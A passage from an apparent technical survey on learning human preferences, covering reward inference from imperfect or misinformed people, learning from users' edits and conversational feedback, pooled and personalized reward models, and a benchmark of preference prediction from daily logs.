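In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. In the paper's example, a person has two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set leaves out the other bad path and contains several shorter paths with less lava. The chosen path is the longest in that set and has the most lava, so the robot infers that the person likes both long paths and lava.

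A robot whose set contains all the person's options avoids this if the person had at least two options, because the set then includes something worse than their choice. The advice does not help the peanut shopper, who noticed only one pack, or the person blocked by the sofa. A large set is not always safe either. In another simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That extra path made the robot's result worse by 0.666.

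Freedman and colleagues also report that robots were underconfident when they assumed too many options and overconfident when they assumed too few. The rug example shows the opposite, as does the mathematics when β is large, because a robot that assumes fewer options can rule out fewer weights. The sign of the paper's confidence measure may be reversed, which would not affect the losses in the table.

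### Irrational people can be easier to read

People can also see all their options and weigh them badly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this by changing parts of the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfectly rational agent values a state s:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, r is the immediate reward, and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. Each change gives a different kind of person:

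| What changes | The resulting person |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Sometimes picks a worse action |
| The probabilities P | Is too optimistic, or believes they control chance events |
| The rewards r | Feels losses more strongly than gains |
| The discount factor γ | Cares too little about the future |

The researchers used simulated people because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true reward function. In small random environments, when the robot knew exactly how the person was irrational, every kind of irrationality they tried except the altered sense of gains and losses made the reward easier to infer, at some level of intensity, than it was from a perfectly rational person. They had expected the perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

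Rational people with different preferences often do the same thing. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars whether or not they cared much about speed. A short-sighted driver merged if speed mattered little, but went off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. There were four possible reward functions, and the error below is higher when the robot gave less probability to the true one. Assigning all four equal probability would score about 1.386.

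| Steps the driver planned ahead | Error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The robot learned almost nothing from the driver who looked furthest ahead.

Random mistakes can be informative in the same way. A perfectly rational owner always picks the low path for the mug over the high one, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 2. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational owner picks it 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the frequency of mistakes over many choices shows how strongly the owner prefers the low path.

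### The cost of assuming the wrong kind of irrationality

The advantage disappears if the robot has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically irrational person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the robot's initial beliefs.

A small example shows how this happens. A person can stop at a nearby café, which is worth 1 to them, or walk on to a distant one, which is worth either 3 or nothing. The robot starts with even odds on the two values. The person is short-sighted and never thinks about the distant café, so they stop at the near one in either case, and their choice is no evidence about the other. A robot that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 calculates:

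| Value of the distant café | Assumed chance of stopping at the near one | Robot's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88 | 0.98 |

Suppose the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the robot gave to the truth. A robot that keeps even odds always scores 0.69. The robot that learned from watching scores 0.02 if the distant café is worthless and 3.91 if it is the better one. Its average over the two cases is 1.97, so it does worse on average than if it had not watched.

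A rough model of the bias can be enough to avoid this. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was given the type of irrationality but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was also true when the robot correctly treated the person as short-sighted but modelled this with a low discount factor, when the person actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

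These results are a good reason to model known biases, but weaker evidence that real people's irrationality will help. The researchers could vary each bias until they found the most informative strength. Each simulated person also had only one bias, while a real owner may be short-sighted, optimistic and tired at the same time.

### How far a small error can spread

No model of a person will be exact, so a designer needs to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. When actions can vary continuously, as a push can, then for any set of observations and any model of the person, the person's true behavior can be arbitrarily close to the model while the squared error in the inferred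 weights is more than half the largest possible.

The proof constructs a person who behaves as the model predicts, except within tiny intervals around the exact actions in the data. Suppose that, under the model, only people who like the mug high lift it by exactly 10.00 centimetres. The owner likes it low but is much more likely than the model predicts to lift it by between 9.99 and 10.01 centimetres. Because the interval is so narrow, the owner's behaviour overall hardly differs from the model's predictions. A robot that has seen only a lift of 10.00 centimetres will wrongly infer that the owner likes the mug high.

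No real person's habits are likely to line up with the data like this. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases, and prove that on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

θ̃ is the estimate from the robot's model, and θ* is the true set of weights. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction for someone with the weights θ*, averaged over the states the person visits. The squared error is thus at most proportional to the error in the model. To halve the distance between the weights, a designer needs a model four times as accurate by this measure.

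The theorem has two conditions:

- A correct model of the person, applied to the same data, would give a single best answer, and that answer would be θ*.
- The logarithm of the probability of each action curves downwards as the weights change, with a curvature of at least c. This is called *strong log-concavity*, and it must hold for both the person and the robot's model.

Curvature matters because it limits how far θ̃ can be from θ*. With plenty of data, the robot chooses the θ̃ at which its model best fits the person's behaviour. The fit at θ* is worse by at most D. If the fit has a curvature of at least c, it drops by at least cd²/2 at a distance d from its peak. Taking d as the distance between θ̃ and θ* gives cd²/2 ≤ D, which rearranges to the bound. This version needs the curvature only in the robot's model, which the designer can examine.

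For the Boltzmann-rational model with a weighted sum of features, the curvature along one weight is β² times the variance of that feature across the options, weighted by the probability the model gives each option. The curve therefore never bends upwards. But it is flat, with c = 0, if all the available paths tilt the mug equally or if the person has only one option, and then the bound sets no limit. It is also nearly flat when the model gives one option a probability close to 1. For two paths that differ by 1 in a single feature, with β = 1, the factor 2/c is 8 if the model gives both paths equal probability and about 100 if it gives one of them a probability of 0.98.

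More complicated models can violate the second condition. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Whenever a person has to plan several steps, steadily changing one weight can make an action stop being attractive and then become attractive again, and a neural-network reward is not guaranteed to prevent this.

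For the owner of a robot arm, the first condition is the harder one to meet, because two pushes will rarely single out one set of weights, even with a perfect model of the owner. The bound covers only the extra error from a wrong model, not the error from having little data. The bound therefore applies much better to a robot with a few known features and many varied corrections than to one that has just arrived in someone's home.

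It can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues show that if the person is short-sighted, D is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ̃ is the discount factor the robot assumes and γ* is the person's. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, γ̃ = 0.98 and γ* = 0.95, this comes to 1,200. In the paper's grid tests, which had five actions and a reward parameter between 1 and 4, the squared error could never exceed 9.

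The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In the grids and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model of a simulated person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people, then gradually shifted the robot's model from near-perfect play towards that policy. As the model got closer to the policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

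That test had only one unknown number, and the policy combined ten people into one. The robot's model also moved straight towards the truth, which a designer guessing at someone's biases cannot count on. The test is fair evidence that ordinary errors do not usually cause disasters, but it does not show that they never do.

### People with false beliefs

An owner who thinks a mug is full will push the robot's arm to keep the mug upright. If the robot knows that the mug is empty and assumes that the owner knows too, it will infer that the owner cares about keeping mugs upright for its own sake.

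Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study this problem when preferences are inferred from comparisons. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two short clips of the robot moving across a grid. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right next to the treasure. They therefore prefer the clip in which the robot moves left, into a dead end.

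What the robot learns depends on how it thinks people score a clip. One common model, which Christiano and colleagues used, adds up the rewards within the clip and ignores what might come next. Another judges each action by how much worse it is than the best one available. This second model takes the future into account but assumes that the person understands the world correctly, so the robot would infer that the person values the left edge itself. Marklund and Van Roy propose

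score = Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

The sum is the reward within the clip. V(s_T) is the reward the person expects after the clip's last state, and that expectation may be wrong. The robot learns r and V together, then keeps r as the person's goal and discards V. It can separate them because r is added at every step and V only at the end. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and the person's choice between them depends only on r.

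The researchers tested this with two simulated people on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but only one believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning slowed considerably when the researchers gave the people's expectations more weight, but using clips with a shared ending removed most of the difficulty.

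No owner will answer 15,000 questions about a 25-square grid, and the simulated people made their choices using the method's own formula. The more practical lesson is that a robot asking its owner to choose between two ways to carry the mug should end both in the same place, so that the answer depends less on what the owner imagines happening afterwards.

### People who are still learning what they like

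Someone new to films may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what a recommendation system can infer from such a person's choices when it can't see how much they enjoy each film.

They first assume only that the person's choices improve enough that the average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks to zero. The system can then find the person's favourite by predicting that the person likes whatever they chose last time. Its total loss is at most one more than the person's own, if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

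A system that only watches what someone chooses cannot learn with certainty how much they like the alternatives. If someone watches thrillers from the first evening, they may dislike everything else, or they may like all genres equally and never have needed to explore. Both explanations fit what the system observes, so its estimate stays wrong in at least one of the two cases, however long it watches. This matters when no thriller is available and the system has to pick the next best genre.

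The system can learn more if the person keeps making Boltzmann-rational choices while their idea of what they like becomes more accurate. It takes the share of choices p(a) that went to each option and works backwards:

estimated reward of a = (1/β) · (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all options)

The estimates sum to zero, since only the differences between them affect the choices. With β = 1 and 100 films:

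| Genre | Films watched | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 60 | 0.83 |
| Comedy | 30 | 0.14 |
| Documentary | 10 | −0.96 |

If all ten documentaries were early experiments, the estimate for them is too high, because the formula gives early choices the same weight as late ones. This error shrinks as later choices accumulate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person's total error grows like the square root of the number of choices, the system's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee applies only after the person has tried every option, and it is weak for options they rarely pick.

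The paper contains proofs but no experiments. It also assumes that the system knows β and that the person's true tastes stay fixed, so it does not cover recommendations that change what people want. The result is still a reason to be cautious when inferring tastes from a new user's history. Someone who watches ten documentaries in the first month may like documentaries or may still be finding out what they like, and simply counting views does not distinguish the two cases.

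### Learning how a person errs

A robot could learn a model of human error from data instead of choosing one in advance, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that behaviour alone is not enough. They mention two assumptions that researchers have used to make this learning possible. One is that people plan in a nearly Boltzmann-rational way, so the robot starts from that model and adjusts it. The other is that the robot can train on examples where it already knows the person's reward.

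Hong and colleagues report that Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn general biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues add that the method had only a very limited advantage over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues attributed this to their neural-network planner, which was less reliable than exact planning. If so, better planners might help, but the method would still need one of the two assumptions.

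A robot could collect data with a known reward from one person by having its owner spend a few minutes moving the arm to places it names. It could then measure whether the owner pushes too hard, reacts late or pulls the arm towards themselves. Bobu and colleagues similarly used pushes with a known purpose to learn a missing feature. The exercise with the owner would reveal errors of movement better than errors of judgement. An owner who can place a mug exactly where the robot asks may still choose a spot they later regret, such as the edge of the desk.

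## Learning a user's preferences from edits and conversation

When a user edits an assistant's draft, the edit is like a push on a robot arm, with the draft as the planned path and the edited text as the path the user wanted. The assistant's task is easier in one respect, because a user who edits an email provides the whole corrected text, while a push changes the movement at only one moment and the robot has to infer the rest.

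Suppose the assistant writes: "Hi Sam, I hope you had a lovely weekend. The meeting is now on Friday at ten. Please do not hesitate to contact me with any questions." The user deletes both polite sentences and sends the other ten words. If the assistant counted words and pleasantries as separate features, the all-at-once update used for pushes would lower both weights, because the edited email has fewer of each.

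The assistant still would not know why the user made the edit. The user may want shorter emails, dislike pleasantries, or know Sam too well to need them. Text also has far more features than the path of a mug, and nobody has listed them beforehand.

### Describing the preference in words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, avoid a fixed list of features by having a language model describe the preference in ordinary words. Their framework, PRELUDE, divides the work into rounds. In round t the assistant receives a context x_t, which contains the request and any other relevant information. It guesses the user's preference from earlier rounds and writes a draft y_t, which the user edits to y′_t. The assistant tries to keep the total cost of the edits low:

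total cost = Σ distance(y_t, y′_t), summing over the rounds

The distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Gao and colleagues count in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. If every word is one token and we ignore punctuation, the distance between Sam's original email and the edited version is 17.

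Their algorithm, CIPHER, would handle the emails like this:

1. It has no history yet, so it writes an ordinary draft, and the user cuts 17 words.
2. The cost is above a set tolerance, so CIPHER asks the language model which preference best explains the edit. The answer might be "brief, no pleasantries, no closing line". CIPHER stores this description with a numerical summary of the context.
3. The next day the user asks for a note to another colleague. CIPHER finds the stored contexts most similar to this one, merges their descriptions into one, and adds the result to the model's instructions.
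4. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it has just used with the new context.

The last step treats an unedited draft as approved. Gao and colleagues chose it because a language model prompted to explain a missing edit would output that the user has no preference. But a user who sends a draft unread because they are in a hurry also reinforces the preferences CIPHER had already inferred.

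Storing the context with each preference should stop CIPHER from applying a rule for work emails to a letter of condolence. This protection is weak at first, because CIPHER retrieves everything it has stored when the history is short. But the user can read the stored description and correct it, which is hard with a list of weights.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with a simulated user, GPT-4, which checked each draft against a hidden preference and edited any draft that did not comply. The preference depended on the document's source, which the assistant never saw. For emails about personal problems, for example, the preference was "informal, conversational, short, no closing". The table shows the total cost over 200 rounds.

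| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all contexts, constantly updated | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown to the model as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, merging five descriptions | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, using a single description for every context was worse than no learning. The paper's headline reductions in edits are 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, but the 73% comes from a version that measures similarity differently from the one in the table, which cut email edits by 68%.

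CIPHER's descriptions were less accurate than the reduction in editing suggests. They were closer to the true preference than to any other source's preference in only 48% of summaries and 47% of emails, compared with 20% and 25% for guessing. The hidden preferences overlap, since several include brevity, so a partly wrong description can still greatly reduce editing.

Three people also edited a mixture of outputs, and they made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's texts as to texts written with the true preference. The researchers had told them which preferences to follow, so even this part of the study did not test whether CIPHER can learn a person's own preferences.

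Real edits also contain information that no preference could explain. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, took 1,136 conversations from logs of real ChatGPT use and asked eight language models to predict the user's next request for a change. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, matched the real request in 47% of cases when it could make five suggestions. Its score was 57% for requests that contained no new information and 18% for those that did, which implies that about a quarter of the requests contained some. In one, the user asked the assistant to add to an email that the team's Monday meeting could host a training session, which the conversation hadn't mentioned before. An assistant that looks for a preference behind every edit may wrongly infer one from a request like this.

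### Three ways to read an edit

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues study how to learn from edits by *fine-tuning*, which changes the language model instead of its instructions. They point out that one edit supplies three kinds of evidence that researchers usually study separately.

| The edit as | What the assistant learns to do | What this assumes |
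|---|---|---|
| A model answer | Write texts like the edited one | The edited text is close to the best one |
| A comparison | Favour the edited text over the draft | The edit was an improvement |
| A cost | Predict how much editing a draft will need, and write drafts that need little | More editing means a worse draft |

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces the text y in context x, and π₀ for the same probability before fine-tuning. To learn from edits as model answers, the assistant maximises the average of

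ln π(y′ | x)

To learn from them as comparisons, it maximises the average of

ln σ( b · [ ln(π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)) − ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) ] )

Here σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), as in the formula for choosing between two options, and b is a positive constant. This is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Like coactive learning, it assumes only that the user's version is better, not necessarily the best.

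To compare the three readings mathematically, Misra and colleagues need a model of how people edit. They assume that

P(user changes y to y′) / P(user changes y′ to y) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

where π* is the ideal assistant for this user, one that needs little editing without departing far from the original model. If the user is four times as likely to cut a long email down to a short one as to expand the short one into the long one, the ideal assistant writes the short one four times as often. This is a doubtful assumption for real users, because deleting a sentence takes less effort than writing one. The formula attributes the whole difference to preference, so it would exaggerate how much people like short emails.

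They also assume that, whatever the draft, the user turns it into the best possible text with at least some probability γ. From these assumptions they prove that editing closes part of the gap between the assistant's texts and the ideal:

gap after editing ≤ (1 − γ) · gap before editing

The gap measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.8 before editing falls to at most 0.08 for a user with γ = 0.9, but could still be 0.72 for a user with γ = 0.1. An assistant that imitates the edited texts will have the same remaining gap, even if it collects more edits from that user.

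Learning from comparisons has no such floor. With enough edits it can come as close to the ideal as the designer likes, but it needs more of them when the drafts and edits poorly cover the texts the trained model might write. Learning from cost has no floor either, and it works best when the cost follows a simple rule and the original model already writes good texts fairly often. Imitation is therefore the best choice when users correct drafts fully, and comparisons are safer when users fix one problem and leave the rest.

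### Strong and weak simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on tasks adapted from CIPHER's, with a language model again playing the user. A *strong* user edited each draft to meet every item in a hidden preference such as "second person narrative, brief, show emotions". A *weak* user edited for only some of the items, chosen at random. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails from one kind of user, and always tested it on a strong user.

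They also tried two combinations. One trains a single model on edits as model answers and as comparisons at the same time. The other keeps several trained models and chooses between them during use. After trying each model once, it picks the one with the lowest value of

average cost so far − a√(ln t / N)

where t is the current round, N is how often it has used that model, and a is a constant that controls how much it explores. The table shows the average edit distance as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

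| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Model answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results on summaries fit the theory of imitation well. Imitating a strong user's edits nearly halved the cost, while imitating a weak user's edits barely reduced it. For weak users, training on comparisons worked better than imitation on both tasks. The theory does not explain why training on strong users' comparisons made the summaries worse than no training. The models trained on comparisons tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers trimmed the repetition, but some of its effects may have remained.

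According to the paper, choosing between models has the smallest worst-case shortfall, 0.159 compared with 0.161 for training on both at once, but this difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The main trends held when a different language model played the user. The researchers did not test learning from cost, because the version they analysed was too hard to implement.

Someone who edits ten drafts a day would need almost three years to produce 10,000 edits. Fine-tuning on that many edits therefore suits a company or a group of similar users better than one person, but pooling edits brings back the problem that people's preferences conflict.

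### What a pooled reward model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what an RLHF reward model learns when its raters disagree. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. In another example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off and do not want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on everyone's comparisons learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly but badly harms those who need the money.

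A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on many people's pooled comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer is preferred to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers.

A Borda count can go against the majority. If 55% of raters rank three email drafts short, long, bulleted, and the other 45% rank them long, bulleted, short, the long draft wins even though most raters prefer the short one.

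| Draft | Chance of beating the first rival | Chance of beating the second rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.55 (long) | 0.55 (bulleted) | 0.55 |
| Long | 0.45 (short) | 1.00 (bulleted) | 0.725 |
| Bulleted | 0.45 (short) | 0.00 (long) | 0.225 |

The model learns to write long emails, though most people prefer the short draft. Without the bulleted draft, it would have learned to write short emails. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

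To address this, they estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that a hidden factor is dividing the raters, but not which raters the current user agrees with.

Hidden context can also affect a model of a single person. If a user wants short notes to colleagues and long letters to family, a reward model that doesn't take the recipient as an input learns an average of the two preferences. CIPHER's results for summaries show a form of the same problem, since using one description of the user's preferences for all contexts was worse than using none.

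### A short list of numbers for each user

A reward model can serve different people if it has an input that represents the user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions. This is the linear reward from the coffee example, with base rewards in place of features. The method infers the weights from ten of the user's responses. Human evaluators preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

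*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum. Variational preference learning (VPL) represents each user by a *latent vector* z, a list of unobserved numbers that the system infers. An encoder network takes a few of the user's comparisons and produces a mean and a variance for each number in z. The system draws z from this distribution, and a decoder network uses it to give any answer y to a request x a score r(x, y, z). The usual formula for choices between two options then turns the scores into the probability of each choice.

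Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average of ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer | x, z) − λ · D_KL( q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z) )

The first part rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. In the second part, q is the encoder's range for this user, p is a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single number with mean μ and variance s² is

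½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

If the encoder places a user at μ = 2 with s² = 0.25, the penalty is 2.32. If it leaves the user at μ = 0 with s² = 1, the penalty is zero. The encoder therefore moves a user away from the centre only when this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the increase in the penalty. This reduces the risk of overfitting to a few comparisons.

Poddar and colleagues simulated the users in the language tests by ranking existing answers according to a single quality. With two types of user, one favouring helpfulness and the other honesty, a pooled model based on GPT-2 predicted 50% of choices and VPL predicted 75%. With four types, the pooled model predicted 53% and VPL 61%. They had removed the pairs of answers on which every type agreed, so the pooled model had little chance of doing better. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions gave the same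 performance with half as many questions.

### When the model ignores the user

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL can stop using the vector z. The decoder sees the whole request and answer, so it can predict most choices without z. The encoder can then reduce its penalty to zero by giving every user the same vector. This failure, called *posterior collapse*, leaves a pooled reward model that only appears to be personal.

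They detect it by inventing an opposite user. If they reverse every choice a person made, a working encoder should produce a very different vector, while a collapsed one produces the same vector as before. In runs that worked, the mean roughly changed sign and the variance stayed the same. Their method trains the encoder to behave this way by adding a penalty that includes

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_reversed))

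Here μ and μ_reversed are the mean vectors for the user and the opposite user, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The term is 0 when the vectors point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way. The table shows the share of choices each method predicted correctly, using an eight-billion-parameter model and artificial users like those Poddar and colleagues built.

| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user |
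|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| VPL with the opposite user and other changes | 63.7% | 62.2% |

VPL collapsed with four types at every setting they tried. With two types, the vector varied between users in this run but the predictions hardly improved, so a vector can differ between users and still be nearly useless. The much higher scores in the original paper are hard to compare with these. Kim and Kim's pooled model scored well above 50%, which suggests that their data contained more pairs on which the users agreed.

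### Changing the assistant instead of the reward

With VPL, a developer still has to train an assistant using the personal reward. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentPersonal, which uses a latent vector to adjust the language model directly. It learns from examples of the answers a user wants, which could include edited emails.

It builds on LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each large matrix of weights. Chen and colleagues place the user's vector between them:

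change for user u = B · diag(z_u) · A

The matrices are the same for everyone, and diag(z_u) scales each direction of change up or down for one user. If one direction happened to make emails shorter, the user who writes to Sam would have a large value for it in z_u. In practice the directions have no labels, so the user cannot inspect them the way they could inspect CIPHER's descriptions.

In training, the encoder sees some of a user's examples, and the adjusted model has to reproduce others. The system minimises

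prediction error on the other examples + λ · D_KL( q(z_u | examples seen) ‖ p(z) )

This is nearly the same trade-off as in VPL, but with answers instead of comparisons. For a new user, the system only has to run the encoder, which took about 0.02 seconds for one example, while fine-tuning LoRA for each user took 0.37 seconds.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with showing the examples to an unchanged model. The scores below rate how well the content suited the user, and higher is better. HiCUPID tests personal assistants, and PRISM contains real people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the answers.

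| Examples seen | HiCUPID, LatentPersonal | HiCUPID, examples shown | PRISM, LatentPersonal | PRISM, examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95 | 3.85 | 4.28 | 4.11 |
| 2 | 5.92 | 4.25 | 4.82 | 4.71 |
| 4 | 5.94 | 4.64 | 5.30 | 4.82 |
| 8 | 6.24 | 5.52 | 5.79 | 5.84 |

With no examples, the unchanged model scored 3.57 on HiCUPID and 4.18 on PRISM. On HiCUPID, one example produced nearly the whole gain, and the next three added nothing. Much of the gain probably came from the shared matrices, which had learned what good answers in this collection look like, and less from knowledge of the individual. On PRISM, one example hardly helped, and with eight, the simpler method scored slightly higher.

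The paper reports that performance falls sharply when z_u is set to zero. But in the formula, a zero vector also switches off the shared matrices, so this drop alone doesn't show that z_u carries personal information. A better test replaced each user's vector with another user's or with the average vector. Users' own vectors worked best, so they do carry some personal information.

### Ordinary replies as feedback

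Many people never edit a draft directly. They ask the assistant to do it again, complain, or move on. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
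| Another attempt, with feedback or clarification | 26.51% |
| The same request repeated | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback. There is therefore plenty of evidence, most of it about what went wrong.

Feedback in conversation is also hard to recognise. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 109 real conversations. They separated praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. When GPT-4o-mini did the same task, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Newer models may do better, but the two human annotators also disagreed at times.

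Researchers also disagree about what some replies mean. If a user writes "Can you tell me more about the second point?", Liu and colleagues would count this as negative feedback because the answer left something out. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on such conversations, counts a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive because the user is engaged. Both readings are plausible, but the system learns opposite things from the message depending on which one is used.

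Silence is just as ambiguous, because a user who moves to a new topic may be satisfied or may have given up. WildReward treats an unclear reply as positive only if the user clearly approved of an answer on a similar subject within two turns, and discards other unclear replies. This is more cautious than CIPHER's rule for unedited drafts, but it loses the evidence from users who say little.

Training on praise can reward unsafe answers as well as flattery. Liu and colleagues found that the requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised the model for answering when it should have refused.

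A complaint can at least say what to change. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer in the light of the user's reply, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also gave the model a short description of the user, drawn from that person's earlier conversations, and changed the DPO formula so that every probability depended on this description, p_u, as well as on the conversation:

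π(y | x) becomes π(y | x, p_u)

The trained model did better than several alternatives at personalization and following instructions, and a study with human judges found similar trends. Jin and colleagues kept the real users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from the model they were training, so a request to be briefer might follow an answer that was already brief. In a separate test on reasoning problems, simulated users pointed out where a solution went wrong, and average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

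Liu and colleagues obtained weaker results from a similar idea. They had a stronger model answer the original request again, with or without the user's complaint. A reward model given the complaint scored the answer written with it higher only 48% of the time. Training on answers that used the complaint helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. The complaint may add little because a better model can fix the problem without being told about it.

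Both studies trained one model on many people's replies. An assistant that serves one person also has to work out which replies express a lasting preference. For *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experienced ChatGPT users and examined 1,445 of their prompts. Requests such as "make this simple enough for a primary school student" made sense only with the answer that came before them. The users also reworded their requests until the model responded well, then kept the wording that worked. Wan and colleagues built a system that saves wording that has worked before. However, one participant described dropping a prompt that performed poorly even if it expressed what they wanted. A system that learns only from requests that worked would miss that preference, even though the assistant has yet to satisfy it.

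## Predicting unstated preferences from a user's history, and when to ask

An assistant can learn from edits only after it has produced something for the user to edit. A user who asks for a flight without mentioning price or seat expects the assistant to know their preferences already, or to ask. The assistant may have months of bookings, messages and purchases, none of which mention flights. It then has to infer preferences the user never stated and recognise which details the records don't contain.

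### Forty-two people's daily logs

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, built JARVIS-Bench to measure how well language models infer preferences from a record of someone's life. Seventy people signed up, and the researchers kept 42, excluding 14 who logged too little, six who left a survey incomplete and eight who did not confirm that their finished record was plausible. Each of the 42 logged meals, work, shopping, entertainment and other events for 28 to 44 days. They also answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the models had to predict their answers.

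Real logs have many gaps, so the researchers had a language model write extra events to fill them. About half of the roughly 440 events in each record are synthetic. The model had a summary of the person's survey answers, and it planted clues to some of those answers in the events, such as a late dinner.

The researchers tested 54 models with increasing amounts of information. GPT-6 Astra had the best score both with the whole record and with everything.

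| What the model sees | Average of 54 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| The first 14 days of the record | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| The whole record | 47.2% | 55.0% |
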